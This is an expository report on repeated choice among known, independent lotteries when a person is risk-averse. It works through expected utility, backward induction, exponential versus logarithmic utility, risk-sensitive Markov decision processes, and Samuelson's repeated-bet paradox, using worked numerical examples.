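# Repeated choice among known, independent lotteries when risk matters

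## The decision problem, its terms and two example lotteries

Repeated choice among known, independent lotteries is a problem in decision theory. A person chooses one lottery from a fixed set, each a random payoff with known odds, sees what it pays, and chooses again for some number of rounds. If only the average payoff mattered, the person could choose the lottery with the highest average every time. The problem is harder when the person also cares about risk, because the right choice in a round may then depend on earlier payoffs and the number of rounds left, and it depends heavily on what the person means by risk.

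This report uses two example lotteries throughout. Each has two equally likely payoffs, 4 or −2 for the bold lottery and 1 or 0 for the cautious one. The bold lottery pays more on average but can lose money, while the cautious one never does. The unit can be a dollar or a thousand dollars, as long as it stays the same.

### The problem stated exactly

This decision problem follows Chen, Epstein and Zhang (2024), *Approximate Optimality and the Risk/Reward Tradeoff Given Repeated Gambles*. A person faces K lotteries and knows the full payoff distribution of each. In each round, the person chooses exactly one lottery and cannot split the round among several. Payoffs are independent across lotteries and across rounds, so a win on one lottery does not change the chance of winning on it again. The person sees all earlier payoffs before each choice. The number of rounds, n, is called the horizon.

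A policy is a rule that specifies which lottery to take after every possible history. "Always bold" is a policy that specializes, since it takes the same lottery whatever happens. "Start bold, stay bold after a win, turn cautious after a loss" is a policy that switches. The number of policies grows so quickly with the number of rounds that listing them all is not a practical way to find the best one. With two lotteries of two payoffs each, there are 2 policies for one round, 8 for two rounds (a first choice, then a choice after each payoff it may bring), 128 for three rounds and more than two billion for five. For short horizons, the best policy can be found by working backwards from the last round. Chen and colleagues consider the finite problem generally intractable, so they look for asymptotically optimal policies, which are as good as any other in the limit as the horizon grows.

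"Best" needs a criterion, a rule that ranks policies by the random payoffs they produce. The usual ones rest on a handful of measures.

### Average, spread and attitude to risk

The mean of a lottery is its average payoff, weighted by probability, which is 1 for the bold lottery and 0.5 for the cautious one. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Both payoffs of the bold lottery are 3 away from its mean, so its variance is 9. Both payoffs of the cautious lottery are 0.5 away from its mean, so its variance is 0.25. If the sequence of lotteries is fixed in advance, their variances add because the lotteries are independent. Two rounds of the bold lottery have a mean of 2 and a variance of 18, and one round of each lottery has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 9.25.

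So the bold lottery has twice the mean and 36 times the variance. Whether it is the better choice depends on the person, and expected utility is the standard way to account for that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) defines a lottery's expected utility as the sum of the utilities u(x) of its outcomes x, weighted by their probabilities. Strictly, when the outcomes are money, x is the person's total wealth, not just the latest payoff. For someone with a wealth of 10 and the utility function u(w) = ln w, the natural logarithm, the bold lottery leads to a wealth of 14 or 8 and has an expected utility of 2.359. The cautious lottery leads to 11 or 10 and has an expected utility of 2.350, so this person should narrowly prefer the bold one.

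The logarithm is concave, so it rises more and more slowly. Starting from 10, a gain of 3 adds 0.262 to utility, while a loss of 3 subtracts 0.357. A person is risk-averse if, for every lottery, they prefer receiving its mean for certain to playing it. In expected utility theory, this holds exactly when their utility function is concave, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Attitudes Towards Risk* derives from Jensen's inequality.

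Utility has no natural unit, so a difference of 0.009 is hard to interpret. A lottery's certainty equivalent, the sure amount exactly as good as the lottery, expresses its value in money. For logarithmic utility and two equally likely wealth levels, it is the square root of their product. The bold lottery is therefore worth a sure wealth of √(14 × 8) = 10.583, a gain of 0.583. The cautious lottery is worth a gain of 0.488. The bold lottery's mean gain is 1, and economists call the difference of 0.417 between this and its sure gain the risk premium.

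Absolute risk aversion measures how strongly concave the utility function is at a given wealth. It equals −u''(w)/u'(w), the function's curvature divided by its slope. For the logarithm this is 1/w, which is 0.1 at a wealth of 10 and 0.05 at a wealth of 20. Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970), in *Another Type of Risk Aversion*, credit John Pratt with showing that when this measure falls as wealth rises, the risk premium on a given lottery falls too. For example, the premium on the bold lottery falls to 0.215 at a wealth of 20.

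Exponential utility, u(w) = −exp(−aw), has the same absolute risk aversion, a, at every wealth. With a = 0.1 the certainty equivalents are 0.557 for bold and 0.488 for cautious. With a = 0.2 they are 0.149 and 0.475. The ranking changes near a = 0.116. When payoffs follow a normal distribution, the certainty equivalent equals the mean minus a/2 times the variance. Two-point lotteries are not normal, but at a = 0.1 this formula still gives 0.55 for the bold lottery. At a = 0.2 it gives 0.10, a poor estimate of the true 0.149.

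### Why the past can matter with nothing left to learn

Since the person knows the odds and the draws are independent, past payoffs carry no information about future ones. But Chen and colleagues note that past payoffs may influence the person's attitude towards the risk of current and future choices. A person who cares about the final total evaluates the next payoff as an addition to the total so far, and the utility function may be more curved at one total than at another.

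Suppose one round is left and utility is logarithmic. Comparing average logarithms amounts to comparing products, so the bold lottery is better when (w + 4)(w − 2) > (w + 1)w, which simplifies to w > 8. Now suppose the person starts with 9 and plays the bold lottery in the first of two rounds. The same two lotteries are available in the second round, but the better choice depends on the person's new wealth. The bold lottery is better after a win, which brings wealth to 13, and the cautious lottery is better after a loss, which brings it to 7.

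Exponential utility removes the effect. Because exp(−a(w + x)) equals exp(−aw) times exp(−ax), past wealth w multiplies both lotteries' expected utilities by the same positive factor and doesn't affect which is larger. A person with this utility function makes the same last choice at a wealth of 7 as at 13.

Wolitzky states in *Attitudes toward Risk* that if absolute risk aversion decreases with wealth, a person who accepts a gamble at one wealth also accepts it at any higher wealth. This result does not quite cover the logarithmic example, because it compares a gamble with keeping current wealth for certain. Here both options are risky, which Chen and colleagues single out as a serious complication. The pattern still holds for the bold and cautious lotteries. Switching from cautious to bold raises the good payoff from 1 to 4 and lowers the bad payoff from 0 to −2. The whole gain lies above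 the whole loss, so decreasing risk aversion favors the switch more as wealth grows. The pattern may not hold for pairs of lotteries whose gains and losses are not separated in this way.

### Unknown odds, and assets that can be split

Papers on multi-armed bandits pose almost the same problem, except that the player does not know the distribution of each lottery's payoffs. The name comes from slot machines, and each lottery is called an arm. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, traces the field back to work by Thompson in 1933. The central difficulty is the conflict between exploitation, which means playing the arm that looks best so far, and exploration, which means trying the others to find out whether they are better. Researchers usually score a policy by its regret. Vakili and Zhao (2016), in *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit Problems under Mean-Variance Measure*,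 describe the classic measure of regret as the expected loss relative to a player who knows all the distributions and always plays the best arm. The person in the known-odds problem already knows the distributions, so the choice is difficult only because of risk, which most of the bandit literature ignores.

When the odds are unknown, each payoff is also evidence about them. Suppose the bold lottery wins either two times in three or one time in three, and the person thinks the two cases equally likely. Its expected payoff starts at 1. The person should raise that estimate to 1.33 after a single win, or lower it to 0.67 after a single loss. With known odds, it stays at 1 whatever the results. McCardle and Winkler (1992), in *Repeated Gambles, Learning, and Risk Aversion*, found that some reasonable-looking risk-averse utility functions can lead to highly risk-taking first decisions when the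 person is learning the odds, because gains and losses indicate future prospects. This effect cannot arise when the odds are known, which is a good reason to study that case separately, and also a reason not to apply its results to a gambler who is still learning the odds.

Portfolio theory changes a different assumption by allowing an investor to hold several assets at once, in any proportion. Half a unit of the bold lottery plus half a unit of the cautious one has a mean of 0.75 and a variance of 2.31. A person who must take one lottery whole, and tosses a coin to pick it, gets the same mean but a variance of 4.69, because the coin toss does not spread the risk within the round. That person can diversify only over time, by taking different lotteries in different rounds. Chen and colleagues note Paul Samuelson's argument that diversifying over time is inferior to diversifying within a round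 when both are available.

Because the lotteries are indivisible, a risk-averse person may well also refuse the bold one entirely. A risk-averse investor who can buy any amount of an asset will always buy a little if it beats the safe return on average, because the investor is nearly risk-neutral about small enough risks. By the same reasoning, anyone with a smooth, increasing, concave utility function would swap at least a small part of the cautious lottery for the bold one if the lotteries could be divided.

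### Questions to settle before any calculation

Payoffs here are added to wealth unless stated otherwise, but they can also multiply it. The bold lottery might pay 4 or −2 regardless of wealth, or it might raise wealth by 40% or cut it by 20%. These versions are the same at a wealth of 10, but after one win and one loss from there, the additive version leaves 12 and the multiplicative one 11.2. When payoffs are proportional to wealth, the relevant measure is relative risk aversion, which is absolute risk aversion times wealth. For logarithmic utility this equals 1 at every level of wealth, so the person who changed lotteries at a wealth of 8 would never change if both lotteries paid in proportion to wealth.

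The number of rounds matters too, and so does whether the person knows it, because someone who does not know which round is the last cannot plan backwards from it. One round of the bold lottery loses money half the time. Ten rounds lose money overall about 17% of the time, but the worst possible loss grows from 2 to 20. People have long disagreed about whether the lower chance of losing or the larger possible loss should matter more.

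Whether the person may stop also matters. In *Repeated Optional Gambles and Risk Aversion*, Gollier (1996) studied a gambler who can accept or refuse a lottery in each round, and found that the gambler is always more willing to gamble today if more identical lotteries will be offered later. This can fail when the later lotteries differ from today's. In the present problem, the option to stop can be added as another lottery that pays 0 for certain. In the running example, adding it would change nothing for a person who maximizes the expected utility of the total and prefers more to less, because the cautious lottery never pays less than 0 and sometimes pays more.

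The answer depends most on whether risk is measured on the total or on each payoff. A run that pays 4 and then −2 has the same total, 2, as a run that pays 1 and then 1. A criterion applied to the total treats the two runs as equal, while one applied to single payoffs treats the first as volatile and the second as perfectly steady. In Vakili and Zhao's examples, a holder of a financial security may want to avoid fluctuations along the way, whereas someone saving for retirement may care mainly about the final sum. A person may also count only what falls below some reference level, as semivariance does by averaging squared deviations below that level. With a reference level of 0, one round of the bold lottery has a semivariance of 2 and one round of the cautious lottery has a semivariance of 0. With a reference level of 1, the figures are 4.5 and 0.5, so the choice of reference level is part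 of the criterion.

### A website choosing headlines

Chen and colleagues offer slot machines, news headlines and online advertisements as settings that fit the model well. For example, a news site may have several headlines for the same article and show each visitor exactly one. The reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. Visitors arrive independently, and thousands of rounds go by in a short time. Like the model, work on content experiments often makes the simplifying assumption that each headline has a constant click rate, as *LOLA* (2024) does.

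The assumption of known odds is the model's weak point in practice. *A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to News Headline Testing* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes how Yahoo's front page tested headlines. For the first hour the site showed every version of a headline equally often, and then it showed everyone the winner. That hour accounted for as much as 24.36% of all the times readers saw the articles, a large share to use for learning what the known-odds model takes as given. The click rates also changed over time, with an average gap of 12% between the first hour and later. The site also did not see each payoff before the next choice, because its systems processed clicks in batches. The bandit method that Mao and colleagues propose instead updates every five minutes, and in their simulations it drew 3.69% more clicks.

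A large stock of past tests does not fully solve this problem. In *The Upworthy Research Archive*, Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) published 32,487 experiments in which the media company Upworthy showed randomly assigned viewers different headlines and images. Their *Correction to: The Upworthy Research Archive* later reported likely faults in the randomization that may have affected 7,004 of the experiments, or 22%. Click rates estimated from those tests would be unreliable as "known odds".

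If the site did know its click rates and they never changed, though, the headline problem would be too easy. A headline that 12% of visitors click has a higher variance than one that 10% click (0.106 against 0.090), but all the extra variance comes from extra clicks. Anyone who judges by total clicks and wants more of them would show every visitor the 12% headline, however much they dislike risk.

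Advertisements make a better test, because the price of a click differs from one ad to the next. An ad that earns $2 from 1% of visitors has a mean of 2 cents per visitor. One that earns 15 cents from 10% of visitors has a mean of 1.5 cents and about a twentieth of the variance, so the ad with the higher mean is also the riskier one. Over a million visitors, however, the riskier ad earns about $20,000, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of roughly $200, while the steadier one earns about $15,000. Only an extremely risk-averse site would choose the steadier ad. Risk matters far more to the gambler at the slot machines, who has little money and a limited number of pulls, than it does to the website.

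## Finding the best policy for a fixed number of rounds

With one round left, a person only has to compare the expected utility of the lotteries at their current wealth. With two rounds left, they can work out what they would choose in the last round at every wealth they might have by then, and use those choices to pick a lottery for the current round. Backward induction repeats this step until it reaches the first round. It finds the best policy for anyone who ranks policies by the expected utility of final wealth.

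### Working back from the last round

Let Vₖ(w) be the highest expected utility a person can reach with wealth w and k rounds left. Write Xᵢ for the payoff of lottery i, and E[ ] for the average weighted by probability. Then:

V₀(w) = u(w)

Vₖ(w) = the largest value, over all lotteries i, of E[Vₖ₋₁(w + Xᵢ)]

The first line sets the value of wealth after the last round equal to its utility. The second line calculates, for each lottery, the average value of the positions it can lead to, and takes the highest of these averages. The lottery with the highest average is the best choice at wealth w with k rounds left, so recording it beside each value gives the policy.

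The best choice in each round depends on the past only through current wealth and the number of rounds left. Two people for whom these are the same face the same lotteries and attach the same utility to every final sum, so a policy that is best for one is best for the other. Bäuerle and Rieder, in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, prove this for any continuous, increasing utility function, in a more general setting where the odds can change with circumstances. They trace the idea of summarizing the past with a running total to work by Kreps in 1977.

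This makes the calculation far smaller than a search through policies. The example lotteries pay whole numbers between −2 and 4, so after m rounds wealth can take at most 6m + 1 values. A five-round problem has more than two billion policies but needs at most 65 entries. A hundred-round problem needs fewer than 30,000 entries.

The table grows faster when the payoffs are not all multiples of a common unit, because each combination of payoff counts can then give a different total. Two lotteries with two payoffs each can produce up to 286 different totals after ten rounds, and ten such lotteries can produce about 20 million. Rounding wealth to a grid keeps the table small but makes the policy approximate.

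### Two rounds by hand

Take a person with logarithmic utility, a wealth of 7 and two rounds to play. Comparing average logarithms again amounts to comparing products of equally likely wealth levels. The last round comes first:

- **At 11, after a bold win,** the bold lottery leads to 15 or 9 (product 135) and the cautious one to 12 or 11 (product 132). Bold is better.
- **At 5, after a bold loss,** the products are 27 for bold and 30 for cautious. Cautious is better.
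- **At 8, after a cautious win,** both products are 72.
- **At 7, after a cautious payoff of 0,** the products are 55 for bold and 56 for cautious. Cautious is better.

In the first round, starting bold is therefore worth 135 × 30 = 4,050 and starting cautious 72 × 56 = 4,032. Taking fourth roots gives certainty equivalents of 7.977 and 7.969, which are gains of 0.977 and 0.969. The best policy is to start bold, stay bold after a win and turn cautious after a loss.

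Yet the same person, with wealth of 7 and only one round left, should choose the cautious lottery. If they had to fix both lotteries in advance, the products would be 4,032 for cautious twice, 3,960 for one of each and 3,645 for bold twice, so they would choose the cautious lottery both times. Starting with the bold lottery is better only because they can switch to the cautious one after a loss and continue with the bold one after a win. Gollier's gambler, who may refuse any round, becomes more willing to bet for a similar reason.

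Two more steps back give the best choice for up to four rounds:

| Wealth | 1 round left | 2 rounds left | 3 rounds left | 4 rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | cautious | cautious | cautious | cautious |
| 6 | cautious | cautious | cautious | bold |
| 7 | cautious | bold | bold | bold |
| 8 | either | bold | bold | bold |
| 9 | bold | bold | bold | bold |

To use the table, the person finds the entry for their current wealth and the number of rounds left, plays the lottery listed there, and repeats this each round. Someone with 7 and three rounds left plays the bold lottery. If they lose, they have 5 with two rounds left and switch to the cautious one.

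Each column changes from cautious to bold only once, so the person needs to remember only one wealth level for each round. *One-Switch Utility Functions and a Measure of Risk* shows that decreasing risk aversion does not guarantee a single change for every pair of gambles, and identifies the small class of utility functions that do guarantee it. For other lotteries, it is safer to compare the options at every wealth level than to search for a single one where the choice changes.

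A risk-averse person who uses backward induction can even find it worth accepting a fair bet. Suppose they have 8 and one round left, and are first offered a chance to win or lose 0.2 on a coin toss. If they refuse, both lotteries give a product of 72 however the coin lands, and multiplying across the two results gives 72 × 72 = 5,184. If they accept and win, they have 8.2 and choose bold, for a product of 75.64. If they lose, they have 7.8 and choose cautious, for a product of 68.64. Multiplying these gives about 5,192, which is more than 5,184, so they should accept.

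Although u is concave, V₁ is not, because it follows the higher of two concave curves and has an upward kink where they cross. In an early round, a person therefore cannot discard a lottery merely because another has the same mean and less spread. They can still safely discard a lottery if another gives at least as high a chance of exceeding every amount, because Vₖ always rises with wealth.

### Why exponential utility needs no table

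For exponential utility, u(w) = −exp(−aw), one comparison settles every round. Let m be the smallest value of E[exp(−aX)] among the lotteries. Then, for every number of rounds k,

Vₖ(w) = −mᵏ exp(−aw).

This is true for k = 0, when it is just the utility function. Suppose it is true for k − 1 rounds. Choosing lottery i with k rounds left then has the value

E[−mᵏ⁻¹ exp(−a(w + Xᵢ))] = −mᵏ⁻¹ exp(−aw) × E[exp(−aXᵢ)].

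Only the last factor depends on the lottery. Because of the minus sign, the best lottery is the one that makes this factor smallest, which gives −mᵏ exp(−aw). So the formula holds for k rounds and, by induction, for any number of rounds. The lottery with the smallest E[exp(−aX)] is therefore best in every round, at every wealth level and for every horizon.

When the sequence of lotteries is fixed in advance, independence alone makes E[exp(−aS)] a product of one factor per round, where S is the total payoff. The induction is still needed because a policy may react to past payoffs. It shows that reacting cannot do better than playing the single best lottery every round, though if two lotteries tie for best, any mixture of them does equally well. Certainty equivalents also add across rounds. At a = 0.1, ten rounds of the bold lottery are worth a sure 5.57, and ten rounds of the cautious one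 are worth 4.88.

In the running example, the bold lottery is better when exp(−4a) + exp(2a) is less than exp(−a) + 1. The two sides are equal at a = 0.1167, so the person should always choose the bold lottery if their risk aversion is below this level and always choose the cautious one if it is above.

The approximation that subtracts a/2 times the variance from the mean slightly underestimates the risk aversion a at which the cautious lottery becomes better. It values the lotteries equally when a is twice the difference in means divided by the difference in variances, which is 2 × 0.5 / 8.75 = 0.114. A more accurate expansion adds a³d⁴/12 to the certainty equivalent of a lottery whose two equally likely payoffs are d above and d below the mean. At a = 0.114, this adds about 0.010 for the bold lottery, where d is 3, and almost nothing for the cautious one, where d is 0.5. The approximation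 undervalues the bold lottery because it treats it like a normal distribution, which has a tail of large losses, although the lottery can never lose more than 2.

### Why only linear and exponential utility work for all lotteries

Conversely, if a person's choice between any two lotteries never depends on wealth, their utility function must be linear or exponential. When the utility function is smooth, such choices imply the same absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′ = a, at every wealth, so u′ must be proportional to exp(−aw).

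Harvey (1987), in *Special Conditions on Risk Attitudes*, proves the result without assuming that the function is smooth or even continuous. The proof needs only one kind of comparison. Suppose that a person is indifferent between keeping their wealth x and betting an amount h when their chance of winning is p. If the same p works at every wealth, then u(x) = p u(x + h) + (1 − p) u(x − h), which rearranges to

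p[u(x + h) − u(x)] = (1 − p)[u(x) − u(x − h)].

So each increase of h in wealth adds (1 − p)/p times as much utility as the one before. If p is one half, the utility steps are equal and the points lie on a straight line. If p is higher, the steps shrink by a constant factor, as they do for exponential utility, where the factor is exp(−ah). If p is lower, the steps grow, which gives the risk-seeking exponential. Repeatedly halving h adds points ever closer together, and because utility always increases with wealth, these points determine the whole curve.

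With a = 0.1, a person needs a 57.4% chance of winning before they will bet 3, however rich they are. With logarithmic utility they need 57.6% at a wealth of 10 but only 53.8% at a wealth of 20.

Expected utility can be derived from conditions on preferences instead of being assumed. Wakker (1989), in *Subjective Expected Utility with Nonincreasing Risk Aversion*, starts from a person's preferences between acts whose payoffs depend on which of at least three states is true. If adding the same amount to every payoff never changes these preferences, and they satisfy a few standard conditions, the person behaves as if maximizing expected utility with a linear or exponential function. One of those conditions is the sure-thing principle, under which the choice between two acts does not depend on what they pay in states where they pay the same. *Constant Exchange Risk Properties* introduces a weaker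 version of wealth independence that also allows four other forms of utility function, including quadratics and sums of two exponentials.

The converse concerns choices among all lotteries, so choosing the same lottery every round does not prove that someone has exponential utility. Someone with logarithmic utility whose wealth never falls to 8 may also choose the bold lottery every round. An observer would need to see choices at other wealth levels or among other lotteries to tell exponential from logarithmic utility.

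### When circumstances change

Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, extended exponential utility to problems in which choices affect later circumstances as well as money. In a Markov decision process, the current state of a system and the person's action together determine the payoff and the probability of each next state. Repeated choice among fixed lotteries is the special case with only one state. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, regard Howard and Matheson's paper as the first in its field and the source of its name.

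With several states, the best action may depend on the state and the number of rounds left, but still not on the money already won. Past wealth factors out as it does for the lotteries, so backward induction needs only a table of states and rounds. One application in Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz's survey is an airline deciding whether to accept a booking at a given fare. The airline has to track its remaining seats, but it can ignore the revenue it has already collected if its utility is exponential and it does not discount later revenue.

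Howard and Matheson also developed a method, called policy iteration, for processes that never end. It starts with a rule that assigns one action to each state, calculates the rule's value, changes the rule wherever another action would do better, and repeats. This value is the long-run certainty equivalent per round. In the lottery problem, each extra round multiplies E[exp(−aS)] by the same factor. With several states, this is true only in the long run, and the factor is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the odds and payoffs. The method assumes that, under every such rule, the system can get from any state to any other and does not move in a fixed cycle.

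With discounting, the same lottery may not be best in every round. Suppose each round's payoff counts 0.9 times as much as the previous round's. Round t + 1 then contributes a factor of E[exp(−a × 0.9ᵗ × X)], so the person acts in that round as if their risk aversion were a × 0.9ᵗ. Risk therefore matters less in later rounds. With a = 0.2, the effective risk aversion stays above the border of 0.1167 for six rounds and then falls below it, so the best plan is to choose the safer lottery for six rounds and the riskier one, which has the higher mean, from then on.

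Jaquette (1976), in *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes*, showed that optimal policies under exponential utility and discounting need not be stationary, meaning they may prescribe different actions in the same state at different times. In Jaquette's example, which Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz work through, one gamble pays 0 or 4 with equal chances, and the other pays 1 nine times in ten and 5 otherwise. With a = 1 and steep discounting, the best plan takes the second gamble once and the first forever after. Backward induction still finds such plans, but as *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes, it has to use a different degree of risk aversion at each step, so the policy depends on the round as well as the state.

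Some researchers avoid this by changing the criterion. They take the certainty equivalent one round at a time and discount that value, instead of applying utility once to the discounted total. If this version values each round's payoff together with the discounted value of the future, a person with a = 0.2 chooses cautious forever. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) uses a recursive formula of this kind because it guarantees an optimal stationary policy, which a learning algorithm can look for. But the new criterion is a different goal, and *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the two criteria can rank the same stationary policies differently.

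### When looking one round ahead is enough

Myopic choice means treating every round as if it were the last. It is optimal for exponential utility with independent lotteries and no discounting, because the best choice does not depend on how many rounds remain. With logarithmic utility and a wealth of 7, it starts too cautiously, although here this lowers the certainty equivalent by only 0.009.

Choosing the same lottery every round is also optimal for any utility function if that lottery is the best choice for a single round at every wealth the person could reach. For example, a person with logarithmic utility, ten rounds to play and more than 26 to start with should always choose bold, because even after nine losses they would still have more than 8, and bold is better for a single round above that level. The order of independent payoffs does not affect their sum, so the person can treat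 the other nine payoffs as already received. Whatever those payoffs are, bold is better for the remaining round.

Logarithmic utility is easier to maximize when payoffs multiply wealth, because the logarithm of final wealth is then the starting logarithm plus a separate term for each round, and the person can maximize each term in turn. Ferguson and Gilstein (1985), in *A General Investment Model*, show that an investor who has logarithmic utility and can divide wealth freely among investments should always be myopic, even if the odds are unknown or change over time. Under power utility, where utility is proportional to a power of wealth, the same result requires that returns be independent once the investor knows the state of the world, and that past and present returns not help to predict later states. Under exponential utility, the investor must also earn no interest and be able to borrow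 without limit.

When these conditions fail, the error can be large. In one of Ferguson and Gilstein's examples, an investor with square-root utility can bet at even money and initially considers every chance of winning from 0 to 1 equally likely. The best bet is nothing with one round left, but 97.3% of the investor's wealth with 14 rounds left. The early bet is so large because money in hand early on will grow enormously if the chance of winning turns out to be close to 1, and this possibility outweighs the rest. With exponential utility, unknown odds still affect the best bet, but in the opposite direction. An investor with a = 1 who starts with an estimated two-in-three chance of winning should bet 0.347 with one round left and nothing with 13.

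### Checking the state and the final utility

Running a backward-induction program with exponential utility is a useful way to check it for mistakes. With known odds, independent draws and no discounting, every entry in the table should be the same lottery, apart from ties. If the choice varies with wealth, either the program contains a mistake or the problem has a feature that makes the result fail to hold, such as a ban on debt. Under that ban, a person with a wealth of 1 cannot choose the bold lottery because they could not cover its possible loss of 2.

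The opposite symptom is a policy for logarithmic utility that ignores wealth when it should depend on it. This happens if the program resets wealth to its starting value in every round and adds up the utilities. With a starting wealth of 7, the resulting policy would always choose the cautious lottery, even after a win raises wealth to 11.

The table records too little about the past if two histories can end with the same wealth and the same number of rounds left but require different choices. If the odds are unknown, three wins and one loss suggest better prospects than one win and three losses, so the table must also record wins and losses. With discounting and an endless horizon, the number of rounds left no longer distinguishes one round from another, so Bäuerle and Rieder add the current discount factor to the state.

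Even with a complete state, the answer will be wrong if V₀ does not match the person's aim. *Repeated zero-sum games with budget* (Sørensen, 2012) considers two players who play until one has all the money. Suppose each starts with 10 coins, they play for one coin a round, and the weaker player wins 45% of the time. Doubling the stakes doubles that player's average loss per round, so a myopic player, who maximizes average winnings in each round, would refuse. But by the paper's formula, playing every round for two coins raises the weaker player's chance of winning everything from 12% to 27%. For someone who cares only about reaching a target, V₀ should be 1 at or above the target and 0 below it. For someone who penalizes the variance of the total, no V₀ works, because the penalty on each final sum depends on the average final sum.

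## Accepting or refusing the same bet many times

The simplest repeated choice is whether to take one particular bet. Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), describes offering some lunch colleagues a bet on a coin toss. Each could name a side, winning $200 if it came up and losing $100 if it did not. One colleague refused because "I would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but said he would take a hundred such bets. He explained that one toss was too few for the law of averages to work in his favor, while a hundred made him virtually sure to come out ahead.

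The colleague was right about the odds. One bet loses money half the time, but a hundred bets lose money only if 33 or fewer of them win, which happens about once in 2,300 series, and the average gain over the hundred is $5,000. But he also said that he wanted to maximize expected utility, and Samuelson replied that nobody with that aim should refuse each single bet and accept the hundred. Whether Samuelson was right depends on whether the person would also refuse a single bet at other levels of wealth, and on whether they have to play all hundred bets once they start.

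### The theorem and its condition

Under Samuelson's theorem, a person who would refuse the single bet at every wealth they could reach during the series should refuse a series of any length.

The proof starts with the last bet. Whatever the first 99 bets paid, the person now has some wealth w, and by assumption E[u(w + X)] is less than u(w), where X is the payoff of one bet. The hundredth bet therefore lowers expected utility after every possible history, so 99 bets are better than 100. The same reasoning applies to the 99th bet, so 98 are better than 99, and so on down to none. If Wₖ is wealth after k bets, then

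u(W₀) > E[u(W₁)] > E[u(W₂)] > … > E[u(W₁₀₀)].

For this person, each bet makes the series worse, so a hundred bets are worse than one. The option to stop early lets them skip some of the harmful bets, but refusing every bet is still best.

The condition is demanding because, just before the last of a hundred bets, the person could be anywhere from $9,900 below their starting wealth to $19,800 above it. The colleague had said only what he would do at his current wealth. Samuelson warned in a footnote against applying the theorem too broadly. If the single bet becomes acceptable at higher wealth, and losses at lower wealth are not infinitely bad, a long series might be worth taking.

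A person with exponential utility who refuses the bet at one wealth level satisfies the condition, because their choices don't depend on wealth. They are indifferent to the bet when E[exp(−aX)], the average of exp(−200a) and exp(100a), equals 1. This happens when exp(100a) is the golden ratio, 1.618, so a = 0.00481. A person with a higher a refuses one bet and every series of them. At a = 0.005, one bet is as bad as losing $1.65 for certain, and since certainty equivalents add across rounds, a hundred bets are as bad as losing $165. The theorem also applies to any utility function whose absolute risk aversion is above 0.00481 at every wealth level.

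### Averages settle down, totals do not

The law of large numbers implies that the average payoff per bet is very likely to be close to its mean when there are many bets, but the colleague would receive the total. One bet has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 150. Over n bets, the standard deviation is 150/√n for the average and 150√n for the total. These are 15 and 1,500 for a hundred bets, and 1.5 and 15,000 for ten thousand.

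The chance of an overall loss still shrinks as n grows, because the mean total, 50n, grows faster than its standard deviation. But expected utility depends on the size of losses as well as their likelihood, and if utility falls steeply enough, very rare losses can make the whole series worth refusing. At a = 0.005, more than half of the average disutility from a hundred bets comes from series with 18 wins or fewer, which occur about once in 30 billion. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone's utility falls that steeply across a range of $10,000, but it does not make the theorem wrong. Samuelson later made a related objection to investing for the fastest long-run growth.

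Samuelson saw some truth in the saying that there is safety in numbers. The safety comes from dividing the risks among more people. An insurance company that covers twice as many ships doubles its largest possible loss. If it also doubles its number of owners, the largest possible loss per owner stays the same and becomes less likely.

By the same reasoning, the colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $2 against $1. Their total has the same mean as the original single bet, $50, but a standard deviation of $15 instead of $150. A person with logarithmic utility and a wealth of $150 should refuse the single large bet, because it leaves them with either $350 or $50, which is as good to them as a sure √(350 × 50) ≈ $132. The same person should value the hundred small bets at a sure gain of about $49.

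Perhaps the colleague wanted to choose whatever would more probably leave him better off, a rule Samuelson also considered. Someone following this rule would accept the hundred bets, but would also accept two bets, which come out ahead three times in four and which the colleague said he would refuse. They would even accept a 51% chance of winning a million dollars against a 49% chance of losing a million.

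The rule can also produce a cycle. Suppose X pays 1 with a 51% chance and otherwise loses 100, while Z loses 1 with a 51% chance and otherwise pays 100. The rule ranks X above not betting, and not betting above Z. But if X and Z are independent, Z pays more than X about 74% of the time, so the rule also ranks Z above X.

### Utility functions that accept a long series

In *Adding Risks* (1999), Ross argues that accepting a series of good bets, each of which one would refuse alone, is consistent with expected utility and quite common. A simple utility function can produce this behavior, such as one that equals x when the total gain x is positive and 2.5x when it is negative. This function is concave, with a kink at current wealth, and it fits the colleague's remark about feeling the loss more than the gain.

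- **One bet** has an expected utility of ½ × 200 − ½ × 250 = −25, so the person refuses.
- **Two bets** pay 400, 100, 100 or −200 with equal chances. Their expected utility is ¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 500 = 25, so the person accepts.

Samuelson's induction fails here because the person refuses a single bet only when their wealth is within about $33 of the kink. After the first bet they are $200 above it or $100 below it, and either way they would accept another. Samuelson dismissed such kinks as a quibble, since a gift of a dollar would move the person off the kink. That is fair for tiny bets, but this person would need a gift of $34 before accepting a single bet of $200 against $100.

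More generally, what matters is how quickly utility falls as losses grow. Hammarlid (2002), in *When to Accept a Sequence of Gambles*, gives a condition that is easy to check. Set the utility of current wealth to 0, and suppose that some gain would make the person better off. If the disutility of a loss of size y is never more than C × exp(γy), for some constants C and γ, then the average disutility from losses over n bets is at most

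C × E[exp(−γS)] = C × mⁿ,

where S is the total payoff and m is the average of exp(−200γ) and exp(100γ). When m is below 1, this limit shrinks towards zero as n grows. Meanwhile, the chance of a worthwhile gain approaches 1, so the person eventually accepts. For Samuelson's bet, m is below 1 when γ is positive and less than 0.00481, the level at which a person with exponential utility starts refusing the bet. Hammarlid's formula for a sufficient number of bets grows without limit as γ approaches that level.

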